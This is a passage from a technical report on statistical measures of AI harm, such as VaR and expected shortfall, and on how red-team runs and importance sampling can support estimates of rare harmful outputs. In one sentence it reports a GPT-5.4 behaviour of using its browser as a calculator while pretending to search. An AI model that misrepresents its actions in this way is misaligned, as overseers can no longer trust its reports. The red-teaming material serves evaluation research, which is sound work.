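*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs no numerical severity. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. Each annotation records a category of harm and the group that suffered it. The paper ranks nine groups by how serious harm to them is, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Its index, AIH, is the area under a curve that plots these ranks against the cumulative share of annotations. Because AIH uses only the order of the groups,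 relabelling the top group from 9 to 10 doesn't change it.

The area simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AIH}=\frac{\bar r-\tfrac12}{M},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rank and M is the number of groups. AIH therefore does assume distances, because an average of ranks counts every step as equal. The steps even depend on groups that hardly appear in the data. Business and workers are two ranks apart only because investors, who suffered almost none of the recorded harms, come between them.

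AIH is not a tail measure either, because a category with half its harms at rank 1 and half at rank 9 has the same AIH, 0.5, as a category with all its harms at rank 5. AIH also depends heavily on the order of the groups. Political and economic harm has an AIH of 0.85 under the order Vei and colleagues chose, but other orders give anything from 0.13 to 0.86. They found that swapping a few neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of categories, so AIH is robust to small disagreements about the order, but not to large ones.

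Giudici and colleagues extend this work to incidents rated separately for the severity of direct, indirect and inferred harm. They use a Lorenz zonoid, which generalises the Lorenz curve that economists use to show income inequality. For each category of harm, they count the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5 and measure how unequal these counts are. Environmental harm ranks first of ten categories on both of their main indices, but last on AIH for direct harm.

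Environmental harm ranks first because almost all of its incidents have a rating of 1. One of the indices is 0.461 for this category, and it would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. It would still be 0.461 if every 1 became a 5 and every 5 a 1, because the formula does not use the order of the ratings. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity. These indices measure how concentrated the ratings are and cannot replace VaR or ES.

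*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) requires more of the severity scale than ES does, because it multiplies the severity of a harmful request by the probability that a user could carry it out with the model's answer. A model grades severity from 1 to 5, where 5 is catastrophic. It also grades the cost of carrying out the request, which the paper uses to infer the probability. Measuring cost is useful because a severe threat that almost nobody could carry out may matter less than a milder one that anybody could.

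Expected harm, the product of severity and probability, depends on where the severity scale starts as well as on the distances between its grades. Suppose a catastrophic request has severity 5 and a 10% chance of execution, and a minor one has severity 1 and a 60% chance. Their expected harms are 0.5 and 0.6, so the minor request looks worse. If the same grades were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the expected harms would be 0.4 and 0, and the catastrophic request would look worse. Multiplying severity by probability makes sense only if zero means no harm and a score of 5 is five times as bad as a score of 1.

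Abishethvarman and colleagues avoid these assumptions by not combining the grades. Their Attack Severity Curve shows the share of a model's answers at each level from 0 to 4. Readers can find VaR by adding up the shares from the mildest level, and can calculate ES after deciding how bad each level is.

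## What a small sample can guarantee about the tail

A standard error shows how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. A regulator who sets a limit may also want an upper bound on the true VaR or ES that holds with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the severity distribution. A few hundred independent runs are enough to give such a bound for VaR, but no number of runs is enough for ES unless severity has a known maximum.

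This confidence is separate from the level p. It is the share of repeated samples in which the bound would hold.

### Bounding VaR with the worst runs

Each run scores below the VaR at level p with probability at most p, so all n runs do so with probability at most $p^n$. Once $p^n$ is 5% or less, the worst score is an upper bound for VaR with at least 95% confidence. This takes 59 runs at level 95%, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, and 299 runs at level 99%.

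With a larger sample, a less extreme run can serve as the bound. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, explains the general method for simulated losses. The number of losses at or below the true quantile has a binomial distribution, so an analyst can calculate the probability that the quantile lies between any two ranked losses. The j-th worst run is an upper bound on the quantile with at least 95% confidence if a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1−p falls below j at most 5% of the time.

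| Run that serves as the bound | Runs needed at level 95% | Runs needed at level 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 59 | 299 |
| Second-worst | 93 | 473 |
| Third-worst | 124 | 628 |
| Fifth-worst | 181 | 913 |

With 1,000 runs, the bound is the 39th-worst score at level 95% and the fifth-worst at 99%. For model B, the bounds are 10 and 100, compared with VaR estimates of 0 and 10. Model A's bound is 10 at both levels. Model B's apparent advantage in VaR at 95% therefore disappears when the regulator asks for 95% confidence.

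The bound holds for any tail shape, even when many scores tie, as long as the runs are drawn independently from the reference distribution.

A figure with this guarantee usually overstates VaR. Under a power law with α = 3, the worst of 299 runs has a median about 63% above the true 99% VaR, and the fifth-worst of 1,000 runs has a median about 29% above it.

Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, study how often a new loss will exceed the reported figure. They simulated samples of 200 returns with changing volatility and estimated the 99% VaR from each. With one common estimator, new losses exceeded the estimate 1.53% of the time instead of 1%.

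Their remedy divides the permitted 1% between losses beyond VaR and failure of the estimated bound. Suppose an analyst has an upper bound for VaR at 99.1% that holds with 99.9% confidence. A new loss can exceed the bound only if the loss is in the worst 0.9% or the bound has failed, so the probability is at most 0.9% + 0.1% = 1%. Kaji and Kang suggest allowing a 1/n probability of failure, where n is the number of runs, which gives this split for 1,000 runs. The distribution-free bound is then the largest loss among those runs.

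If the runs are independent, a new run is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,001 runs, so it exceeds the tenth-worst of the first 1,000 with probability at most 10/1,001. Using the tenth-worst run as the threshold is therefore enough to keep that probability below 1%.

### Why ES needs a cap

Suppose a method turns 1,000 scores into an upper bound for ES at 95%, and for model A that bound is nearly always 20 or less. Suppose a hidden fault is then added to model A that occurs once in 100,000 runs, with severity 1 million. About 99% of samples contain no instance of the fault and look just like samples from the original model, so the bound is still nearly always 20 or less. But the fault alone adds about 1,000,000/100,000/0.05 = 200 to ES, so the bound is almost always too low.

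If the method's usual bound were 20,000 instead, a fault with severity 1 billion would make it fail in the same way. More runs don't help either, because the fault can be rarer and more severe. VaR at 95% is the same in all these cases.

Kaji and Kang also apply their method to ES. For a portfolio of three assets with 293 observations, their bounds on ES at 95% were at most 70% above the direct estimates, and their bounds on VaR were at most 60% above. These margins depend on the method's assumption that a valid confidence interval is available. For ES, that assumption already restricts how severe an unseen outcome can be.

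The position improves if severity cannot exceed some cap M. Suppose n runs contain no catastrophe. The probability of one could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about 3/n. Anything more likely would have appeared in the sample with more than 95% probability. If all of this probability falls on severity M, unseen catastrophes add about

$$\frac{3}{n}\cdot\frac{M}{1-p}=\frac{3M}{k}$$

to ES, where k is the tail count. (The exact addition is a little smaller, because the catastrophes displace milder runs from the tail.) With 1,000 runs, level 95% and M = 10,000, this comes to 0.003 × 10,000 / 0.05 = 600.

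| Runs without a catastrophe | Highest plausible probability | Possible addition to ES at 95% | Possible addition to ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5,900 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 6 | 30 |

With 100 runs at level 99%, catastrophes could fill the whole tail, so ES could be as high as the cap itself.

Model A's ES at 95% is 10, with a standard error of about 0.3. If its runs could in principle reach a severity of 10,000, the allowance for unseen catastrophes is 2,000 times that standard error. Bringing the allowance down to 10 would take 60,000 runs without a catastrophe. (Rare-event sampling, which deliberately makes severe outcomes more common, can sometimes reduce that number.)

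An allowance of 600 doesn't mean that ES is probably near 600. The runs alone can't justify a probability much lower than 0.3%, but other evidence may, such as tests showing that the model lacks some dangerous skill.

The allowance is also proportional to the cap M, so the choice of cap largely determines the bound. On a rubric from 0 to 7, unseen top scores could add only 3 × 7 / 50 = 0.42 at level 95%. This is reassuring only if the model could do nothing worse than what a score of 7 describes.

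### Quantile risk control

In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) construct bounds that use the whole sample. They sort the losses from smallest to largest and assign each a share $b_i$, chosen so that at least a share $b_i$ of all outcomes are no worse than the i-th loss, with 95% confidence for every i at once. They then build the most pessimistic distribution that these shares allow, which puts the remaining share, $1-b_n$, at the cap. The VaR, ES or spectral measure of this distribution is an upper bound for the true one.

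Without a cap on severity, the remaining share could be arbitrarily severe, so the bound on ES is infinite. Because that share is always at least about 3/n, the method has to allow for unseen catastrophes.

How far the share of outcomes assigned to the cap exceeds 3/n depends on the statistical test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test subtracts the same margin from the observed share of outcomes below each loss, about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 runs. At the 95% level, this assigns more than three quarters of the tail to the cap. The Berk–Jones test uses narrower margins near the extremes, where the observed share varies less from sample to sample. Snell and colleagues narrow these margins further by ignoring mild losses, which do not affect the tail.

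The experiments tested the bounds on several tasks, including one in which a model identified objects in images. Losses ran from 0 to 1, and the confidence level was 95%. The table shows averages over 1,000 random trials.

| Measure and method | Guaranteed maximum | Loss on test data |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, from a single ranked loss | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| ES, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| ES, Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
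| ES, truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The VaR guarantee is 26% above the observed VaR, and even the best ES guarantee is about twice the observed ES. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also criticises this approach for tending to overestimate risk. Some of the excess arises because the bound holds for every choice of weights simultaneously, so a regulator could ask for a different level or a different λ after the test and still get a valid bound.

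*Prompt Risk Control* applies these bounds to language models. It keeps the candidate system prompts whose upper bound is below a target. It assumes that the loss has a maximum and that the validation data are independent draws from the population of inputs the model will receive in use.

In one experiment, Zollo and his co-authors compared 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 user queries. They wanted 95% confidence that VaR at level 92.5% was at most 0.05 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The prompt with the most helpful answers on average exceeded this limit on test data. The answer at its 92.5% quantile recommended bombing a roller coaster. Among the prompts whose upper confidence bound on VaR was within the limit, the most helpful one also stayed within it on test data.

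They also tried to bound toxicity on unscored red-team prompts. They had 38,961 of these prompts and 40,000 scored examples from ordinary conversations. A classifier estimated how much more likely each ordinary example would be among the red-team prompts, and they resampled the scored data using those estimates. This works only if the same input produces the same distribution of toxicity in both populations.

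With resampling, the upper bound on median toxicity was 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the median on test data, 0.00083. Without resampling, the bound was 0.00078, which was too low. A bound on the worst 1% would be based on far fewer relevant examples than a bound on the median.

Chen and colleagues instead try to get closer to the target. Their system generates several responses to a prompt and discards those that an automatic scorer rates above a threshold. To set the threshold, they record the worst human rating among the remaining responses for each calibration prompt. They then estimate ES, or another weighted average of quantiles, from these ratings and add 1.64 standard errors to get an upper bound. They choose the most permissive threshold for which the bounds at that threshold and at every stricter one are below the target.

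The test used 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, 6,000 to set the threshold and 4,000 to check the result. A toxicity model scored responses in place of the human raters. ES on the test prompts stayed below the target at levels 50%, 75% and 90%. The method was also less conservative than versions based on the Berk–Jones test or on a uniform margin, so it discarded fewer responses.

According to the paper's introduction, the guarantee holds for finite samples, but the theorem for this method holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. This difference probably mattered little in the paper's experiment, where the 90% tail contained 600 of the calibration prompts, but it could matter a lot for a red team with ten prompts in the tail.

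Model A shows what can go wrong. At level 95%, all 50 of its tail runs score 10, and the formula for the standard error of ES gives exactly zero. The upper bound is then 10, with no allowance for anything unseen. (The theorem requires continuous scores, so it doesn't cover this case, but nothing in the calculation would alert an analyst who applied it to a coarse rubric.)

### Extrapolating beyond the worst run

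An analyst who has no defensible cap can make an assumption about the shape of the tail instead. Extreme value theory justifies fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses above a high threshold u, which gives a scale σ and a shape ξ. If a share ζ of all runs exceeds u, the estimated probability of a severity above s is

$$P(S>s)=\zeta\Big(1+\frac{\xi(s-u)}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

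Setting this equal to 1−p and solving for s gives VaR:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{1-p}{\zeta}\Big)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

The excesses over VaR follow the same kind of distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(VaR − u). Their mean is this scale divided by 1−ξ, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\mathrm{VaR}_p+\frac{\sigma+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_p-u)}{1-\xi}\qquad(\xi<1).$$

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs exceed a threshold of 20 and that σ is 10. The shape then determines the rest.

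| ξ | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.7 | 89 |
| 0.7 | 49.8 | 153 |
| 0.8 | 52.8 | 234 |
| 0.9 | 56.2 | 482 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | infinite |

Raising ξ from 0.7 to 0.8 raises VaR by 6% and ES by 53%. A new fit with a higher ξ would usually also have a slightly lower σ, which would make both increases a little smaller. Fifty excesses are too few to distinguish between these two values of ξ. The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1+ξ)/√50, or 0.24 at ξ = 0.7, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 1.17. The data are therefore compatible with both an ES below 70 and an infinite ES.

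VaR also becomes sensitive to ξ if the analyst extrapolates further. At the 99.9% level, the same change in ξ raises VaR from 227 to 293. The distribution-free alternative at that level would need 2,995 runs.

When ξ ≥ 1, the severity distribution has no finite mean, so ES is infinite. This can't be seen directly in a sample, because the average of any set of scores is finite, but that average keeps jumping upwards as more runs bring in larger outcomes. The ordinary standard error of ES already fails when ξ ≥ 1/2, although software will still calculate one.

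Real harm has a maximum, if only because the population is finite, but when ξ is 1, the ES depends on that maximum. In the last row of the table, recording every severity above 10,000 as 10,000 would give an ES of about 325. Raising that cap to 1 million would give about 555, and the same 1,000 runs are consistent with both figures.

Extrapolation also cannot detect a separate cause of harm that the sample missed. The chatbot with a rare fault has an ES of about 529 at 99%, mostly because of a failure that occurs once in 2,000 runs. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of missing that failure. If it does, an analyst could fit the ordinary failures perfectly and still report an ES of 30.

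### Remedies and their price

Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, find that the usual practice of fitting a distribution and calculating VaR or ES from it systematically understates risk, especially with small samples, heavy tails and extreme levels. Like Aichele and colleagues, they judge an estimate by the risk that remains when it is used as a safety margin, and call an estimator unbiased if that risk is zero.

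For a normal distribution, the usual estimate of VaR at 99% is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. With 50 observations, the unbiased version uses 2.43 instead, to allow for error in the estimated mean and standard deviation. For generalised Pareto tails, Pitera and Schmidt reduce the bias with a bootstrap algorithm. Both corrections depend on the chosen family of distributions, so they have the same weakness as extrapolation, and neither gives a bound that holds in 95% of samples.

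**Robust estimators.** One extreme score can ruin an average. To limit this effect, Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, divide the sample into blocks and calculate ES for the full sample and for each block. If the full-sample figure falls outside a central range of the block figures, they move it to the nearest end of that range.

The test used a million simulated samples, each with 3,250 losses from a power law with α = 2.2. The true ES at level 90% was 5.2. In 13,637 samples, the ordinary estimate was off by more than 1, and it once reached 99. The new estimate was off by that much in 1,568 samples and never exceeded 7.8. It also did much better than the ordinary estimate at α = 1.5, where the variance is infinite.

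Bartl and Eckstein prove that, when the variance is finite, the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the number of runs. No estimator can improve on that rate in general. But with the constants in their proof, 95% confidence at level 95% would take about 1.5 million runs, though they expect that better constants are possible. They also say that with 250 observations at level 99%, about three of which are in the tail, "purely nonparametric estimators must fail".

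For a safety evaluator, the method's larger drawback is that it treats rare catastrophes as outliers. Suppose 3 of 3,250 otherwise mild runs have severity 10,000. They add 3 × 10,000 / 325 ≈ 92 to the ordinary estimate of ES at 90%. Dividing the runs into blocks of 250 gives 13 blocks, at most three of which contain a catastrophe. Bartl and Eckstein set the top of their central range at the 60th percentile of the blocks, so their estimate would leave out the catastrophes almost entirely.

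That is an advantage if the three scores are a judge's mistakes. In one of their experiments, altering three of 3,250 losses badly distorted the ordinary estimate but hardly affected theirs. A red team should therefore check its most severe runs by hand before using such an estimator, and should not use one if those runs really were that severe.

*Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (He, Tan and Zhou, 2022) presents a regression that models how ES varies with other characteristics while limiting the influence of extreme observations. A red team could use this method to compare types of attack, but would have to make the same check.

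**Estimating at a milder level.** Multiplying ES at 90% by 1.5 to get VaR at 99% is an example of what Danielsson and Zhou call probability shifting. Under a power law, the exact multiplier is

$$10^{1/\alpha}\,\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}.$$

The first factor moves VaR from the 90% to the 99% level, and the second converts ES into VaR. The multiplier is 1.51 at α = 2.5 and 1.27 at α = 5. Danielsson and Zhou choose 1.5 to be cautious about heavy tails.

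In their simulations with 300 observations, shifting cut the standard error by almost half, from 0.27 to 0.14 at α = 3 and from 0.18 to 0.10 at α = 5. The advantage shrinks as samples grow, because more data reduce the standard error but do not correct a wrong multiplier. With 2,500 observations and α = 2.5, the shifted estimate is still 6% too low on average, and its total error, counting both bias and variation, is about the same as the direct estimate's.

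Shifting works less well for a red team that wants ES at 99%. The multiplier for VaR changes little with α because its two factors partly offset each other. The multiplier from ES at 90% to ES at 99% is the first factor alone, which is 1.58 at α = 5, 2.15 at α = 3 and 4.64 at α = 1.5. No single constant approximates all these values well, so the analyst has to estimate the tail index from the same few severe runs.

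## Whether red-team runs support a tail probability at all

The standard errors and bounds so far assume that runs are independent draws from the reference distribution, but red-teamers search for failures, dropping attacks that don't work and building on those that do. Severe outputs are therefore far more common in their runs than in ordinary use. The worst 5% of their runs doesn't correspond to the worst 5% of ordinary use, so VaR and ES depend on how the red-teamers searched as much as on the model.

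### The tail of a search

Suppose a red team makes 500 runs with ordinary questions and 500 with attacks. The ordinary runs all score 0, while 400 of the attack runs score 0, 75 score 10 and 25 score 100. The worst 50 of the 1,000 runs are the 25 that score 100 and 25 of those that score 10, so ES at 95% is their mean, 55. In deployment, the figures depend on how common such attacks are.

| | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% |
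|---|---|---|
| Red-team runs, 50% attacks | 10 | 55 |
| Deployment with 5% attacks | 0 | 6.5 |
| Deployment with 1% attacks | 0 | 1.3 |
| Deployment with 0.1% attacks | 0 | 0.13 |

If attacks make up 1% of use but half of red-team runs, they are 50 times as common in the runs as in use. The worst 5% of runs then corresponds to the worst 0.1% of use.

This bias need not cancel when two models face the same attacks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One set of test prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for an ordinary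 sample of conversations. A likely reason is that prompts chosen because an old model failed on them are a poor guide to where a new one will fail.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers elicit harm, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. VaR and ES depend on all of these too.

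### Three populations a tail can refer to

An evaluator can treat a fixed set of test prompts as the whole population, each equally likely, as *SHARP* in effect does. The choice of prompts then causes no sampling error, and only the model's outputs are random. This suits a developer who wants to compare successive versions of a model. But the tail depends on the choice of prompts, so doubling the number of biology prompts can change ES even if the model stays the same.

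The reference distribution can instead be the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Williams and colleagues approximate these inputs by sampling user messages uniformly from an earlier model's conversations, removing that model's replies and having the new model write its own. They used about 1.3 million conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5.

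The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse, with the simulation predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The behaviour was mild (the model used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search), but the same error for a failure of severity 1,000 would lower its estimated contribution to ES at 95% from 7 to 0.3. VaR at 95% would not change, since both frequencies are far below 5%. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can reduce.

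Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's conversations. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Simulation also misses rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and still recommends red-teaming for anything rarer.

**The worst case under a stated attacker effort.** Chouldechova and colleagues say that a meaningful attack success rate needs a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions under which attackers work. For a tail measure, the conditions can include a number of attempts r, and the severity for each goal is then the worst score in r attempts. If the attempts are independent draws from one severity distribution with P(S ≤ s) = F(s), the worst of them is at most s with probability $F(s)^r$. Therefore

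$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(\text{worst of } r)=\mathrm{VaR}_{p^{1/r}}(\text{one attempt}).$$

The 95% VaR of the worst harm across ten independent attempts is about the 99.5% VaR of a single attempt, and across a hundred attempts it is about the 99.95% VaR. With a single attempt, the 95% VaR is 10 for model A and 0 for model B. With ten attempts, model A's is still 10 but model B's rises to 100, so VaR, like ES, then ranks model B as less safe.

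This figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs in use, but it is the relevant one if determined attackers are the main concern. The evaluator has to fix the search effort in advance, because a longer search finds worse outputs. The effort also has to be set at a level where differences between models can still show. Kaur points out that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. In a tail measure, such a procedure would give every model the top score.

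### Prompts and repeated outputs

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so severity varies between outputs for one prompt as well as between prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, and counted an output as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. When the models always chose the likeliest next word, giving one output per query, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled outputs per query, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

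Many evaluators average the scores for each prompt before looking at the tail, which can lower ES but never raise it. The 5% of prompts with the worst averages account for 5% of all runs, and no 5% of runs can have a higher average than the 5% of runs with the highest scores.

For example, suppose model B's 1,000 runs come from 100 prompts with ten outputs each. Its failures could be spread out, with ten prompts each producing one output that scores 100 and thirty others each producing one that scores 10. They could also be concentrated, with all ten outputs scoring 100 for one prompt and 10 for each of three others.

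| Severity used, 95% level | VaR, spread out | ES, spread out | VaR, concentrated | ES, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output separately | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Average per prompt | 10 | 10 | 0 | 26 |
| Worst of ten per prompt | 100 | 100 | 0 | 26 |

Averaging each prompt's scores lowers ES from 26 to 10 and raises VaR from 0 to 10 when failures are spread across prompts. It changes neither when a prompt always gets the same score. For questions about deployment, outputs should be scored separately, because a user receives a single output rather than an average. The worst of ten outputs is the better measure when an attacker can retry. Averages are useful mainly for deciding which prompts to fix.

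How to divide a budget between prompts and repeats depends on the same choice. For separate outputs, repeats are a poor substitute for new prompts. If each prompt has r outputs, they multiply the variance of the ES estimate by

$$1+(r-1)\rho$$

compared with the same number of runs on different prompts, where ρ is the correlation between two outputs for one prompt in how far they exceed VaR (counting outputs below VaR as zero). With r = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 runs are worth about 180 independent ones.

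Repeats are still worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If writing a prompt costs as much as c runs, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{c(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

For an attack that takes as many resources as 20 runs, this gives four or five repeats at ρ = 0.5 and about nine at ρ = 0.2.

Estimating the tail of the per-prompt averages raises a further problem, which financial engineers know from nested simulation, where they draw market scenarios and then simulate each one repeatedly to estimate its expected loss. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) explains that too few scenarios make the final estimate noisy, while too few repeats make it biased. With too few outputs per prompt, ES is biased upwards because some prompts have bad averages by chance. If all 100 of model B's prompts were equally dangerous, every true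 average would be 1.3, but with ten outputs each, the ES calculated from the worst five observed averages would typically be about 11.

The best split of a budget of runs makes the number of scenarios proportional to the budget to the power 2/3 and the number of repeats per scenario proportional to the budget to the power 1/3. If we ignore the constants, 1,000 runs would mean 100 scenarios (prompts) with ten repeats (outputs) each.

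*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) reports that almost all the budget can go to new scenarios if expected loss changes smoothly from one scenario to the next, because neighbouring scenarios then provide information about each other. Language models don't seem to be this smooth. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite queries without adversarial intent, and some rewrites changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one query about xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A red team can still save runs by repeating mainly the prompts that might belong in the tail, similar to the adaptive methods for ES in *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022).

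### Reweighting a targeted sample

A search can support a tail probability for deployment if the red team knows how much more often it drew each input than users would. Write $P_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the probability of input x in the reference distribution and $P_{\text{red}}(x)$ for its probability in the red team's sampling. Each run gets the weight

$$w=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}{P_{\text{red}}(x)},$$

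and the estimated probability of a severity above s is

$$\widehat P(S>s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1_{\{S_i>s\}}.$$

VaR is the lowest severity at which this probability is at most 1−p, and

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_p=\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p+\frac{1}{n(1-p)}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\max(S_i-\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p,\,0).$$

This method is importance sampling. In the opening example with 1% attacks, each attack run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted ES at 95% is 1.3, as in the table.

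The advantage is precision at extreme levels. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021) notes that ordinary sampling needs impractically many runs at these levels. A thousand inputs from deployment would include about ten attacks and probably no output at 100. Getting 25 such outputs, the number the red team saw, would take about 50,000 deployment inputs.

One run with a large weight can undo this advantage. Suppose one of the 500 ordinary runs had scored 100 instead of 0. Because that run represents 0.198% of use, it would have raised ES at 95% by 0.00198 × 100 / 0.05 ≈ 4, from 1.3 to 5.3, while the 25 severe attack runs together contribute only 1. A score of 10,000 would have raised ES by almost 400. VaR at 95% would be 0 in every case.

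VaR has some protection because a run's weight can change the estimated share of outcomes above a threshold, but its severity counts only as above or below. The large-sample variances show the same difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p\big)\approx\frac{E[w^2\mathbf 1_{\{S>q\}}]-(1-p)^2}{n f(q)^2},$$

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_p\big)\approx\frac{E[w^2(S-q)^2\mathbf 1_{\{S>q\}}]-(1-p)^2m^2}{n(1-p)^2}.$$

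Here q is the true VaR, m is the mean excess over it, and both expectations are over the red team's sampling. With all weights equal to 1, these are the formulas for ordinary samples. For ES, the squared weight multiplies the squared excess, so a run that is both severe and heavily weighted adds the most error to the estimate. VaR is no longer protected from a single run once that run represents more than 1−p of use. At the 99.9% level, the same ordinary run at 100 would raise VaR from 10 to 100.

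Bad weights can make the estimate worse than one from ordinary sampling. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) warns that the variance of some importance-sampling estimators grows as the event gets rarer and can even be infinite.

A red team can check whether a few heavily weighted runs dominate the tail by calculating the effective number of runs there, which is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. With the severe ordinary run included, 101 runs score above 0, but their effective number is 4. Without that run, the check would have given a reassuring 100. Yet 500 harmless ordinary runs are compatible with up to 0.6% of ordinary questions leading to severe harm. At severity 100, that could add about 12 to an ES of 1.3. A red team that wants a figure for deployment therefore needs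 many ordinary runs, even if they seem like a waste of effort.

The weights are usually hard to calculate, because a person who revises a prompt until it works has not drawn it from a distribution with known probabilities. An attack that the red team never tries gets no weight, even if it is common in use, so the estimate omits the harm it causes.

A classifier can estimate weights, as in the *Prompt Risk Control* experiment, but only where test inputs resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell transcripts of several standard safety and capability tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Two sets that are this easy to tell apart hardly overlap, so reweighting the tests cannot make up for the real inputs they lack. Williams and colleagues propose starting from real conversations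 instead, sampling the riskier ones more often and then correcting for that with known weights.

### Estimates of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that any red-teaming method becomes an importance-sampling method if someone can calculate the weights. They made the weights calculable by using artificial input distributions that choose every token (a word or piece of a word) independently. Their targets were single output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, even compared with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, which have the advantage of not needing to find an example of the rare output. The models had at most four layers, so the experiment is a proof of concept.

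Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used realistic queries and measured the probability that the model produces a specified harmful output in response to each one. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolated to the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. In this report's terms, that extrapolated maximum is VaR at level 1−1/n, where n is the number of queries in the larger set and probability takes the place of severity. The method resembles generalised Pareto extrapolation and shares its weakness of relying on a few extreme observations.

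Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse over 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a coming problem, but too rough for a limit on ES. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that this may not hold when attackers adapt. In most experiments they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

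Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. On the 313 queries, their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, about 95% of direct sampling runs of the same size would find no harmful answer.

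The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. The comparison figures come from 10,000 direct samples per query. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of those samples is harmful. Angell and colleagues left queries with no harmful answers out of the comparison and warn that the figures for very low probabilities are unreliable. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 samples cannot confirm them. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outside tester could not apply it to most commercial models.

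Estimates for 30% of the rewritten queries also predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% well. But the split was random and each original query had 25 rewrites, so almost every query in the larger group had similar rewrites of the same original in the smaller one. Predicting the risk of new kinds of request would be harder.

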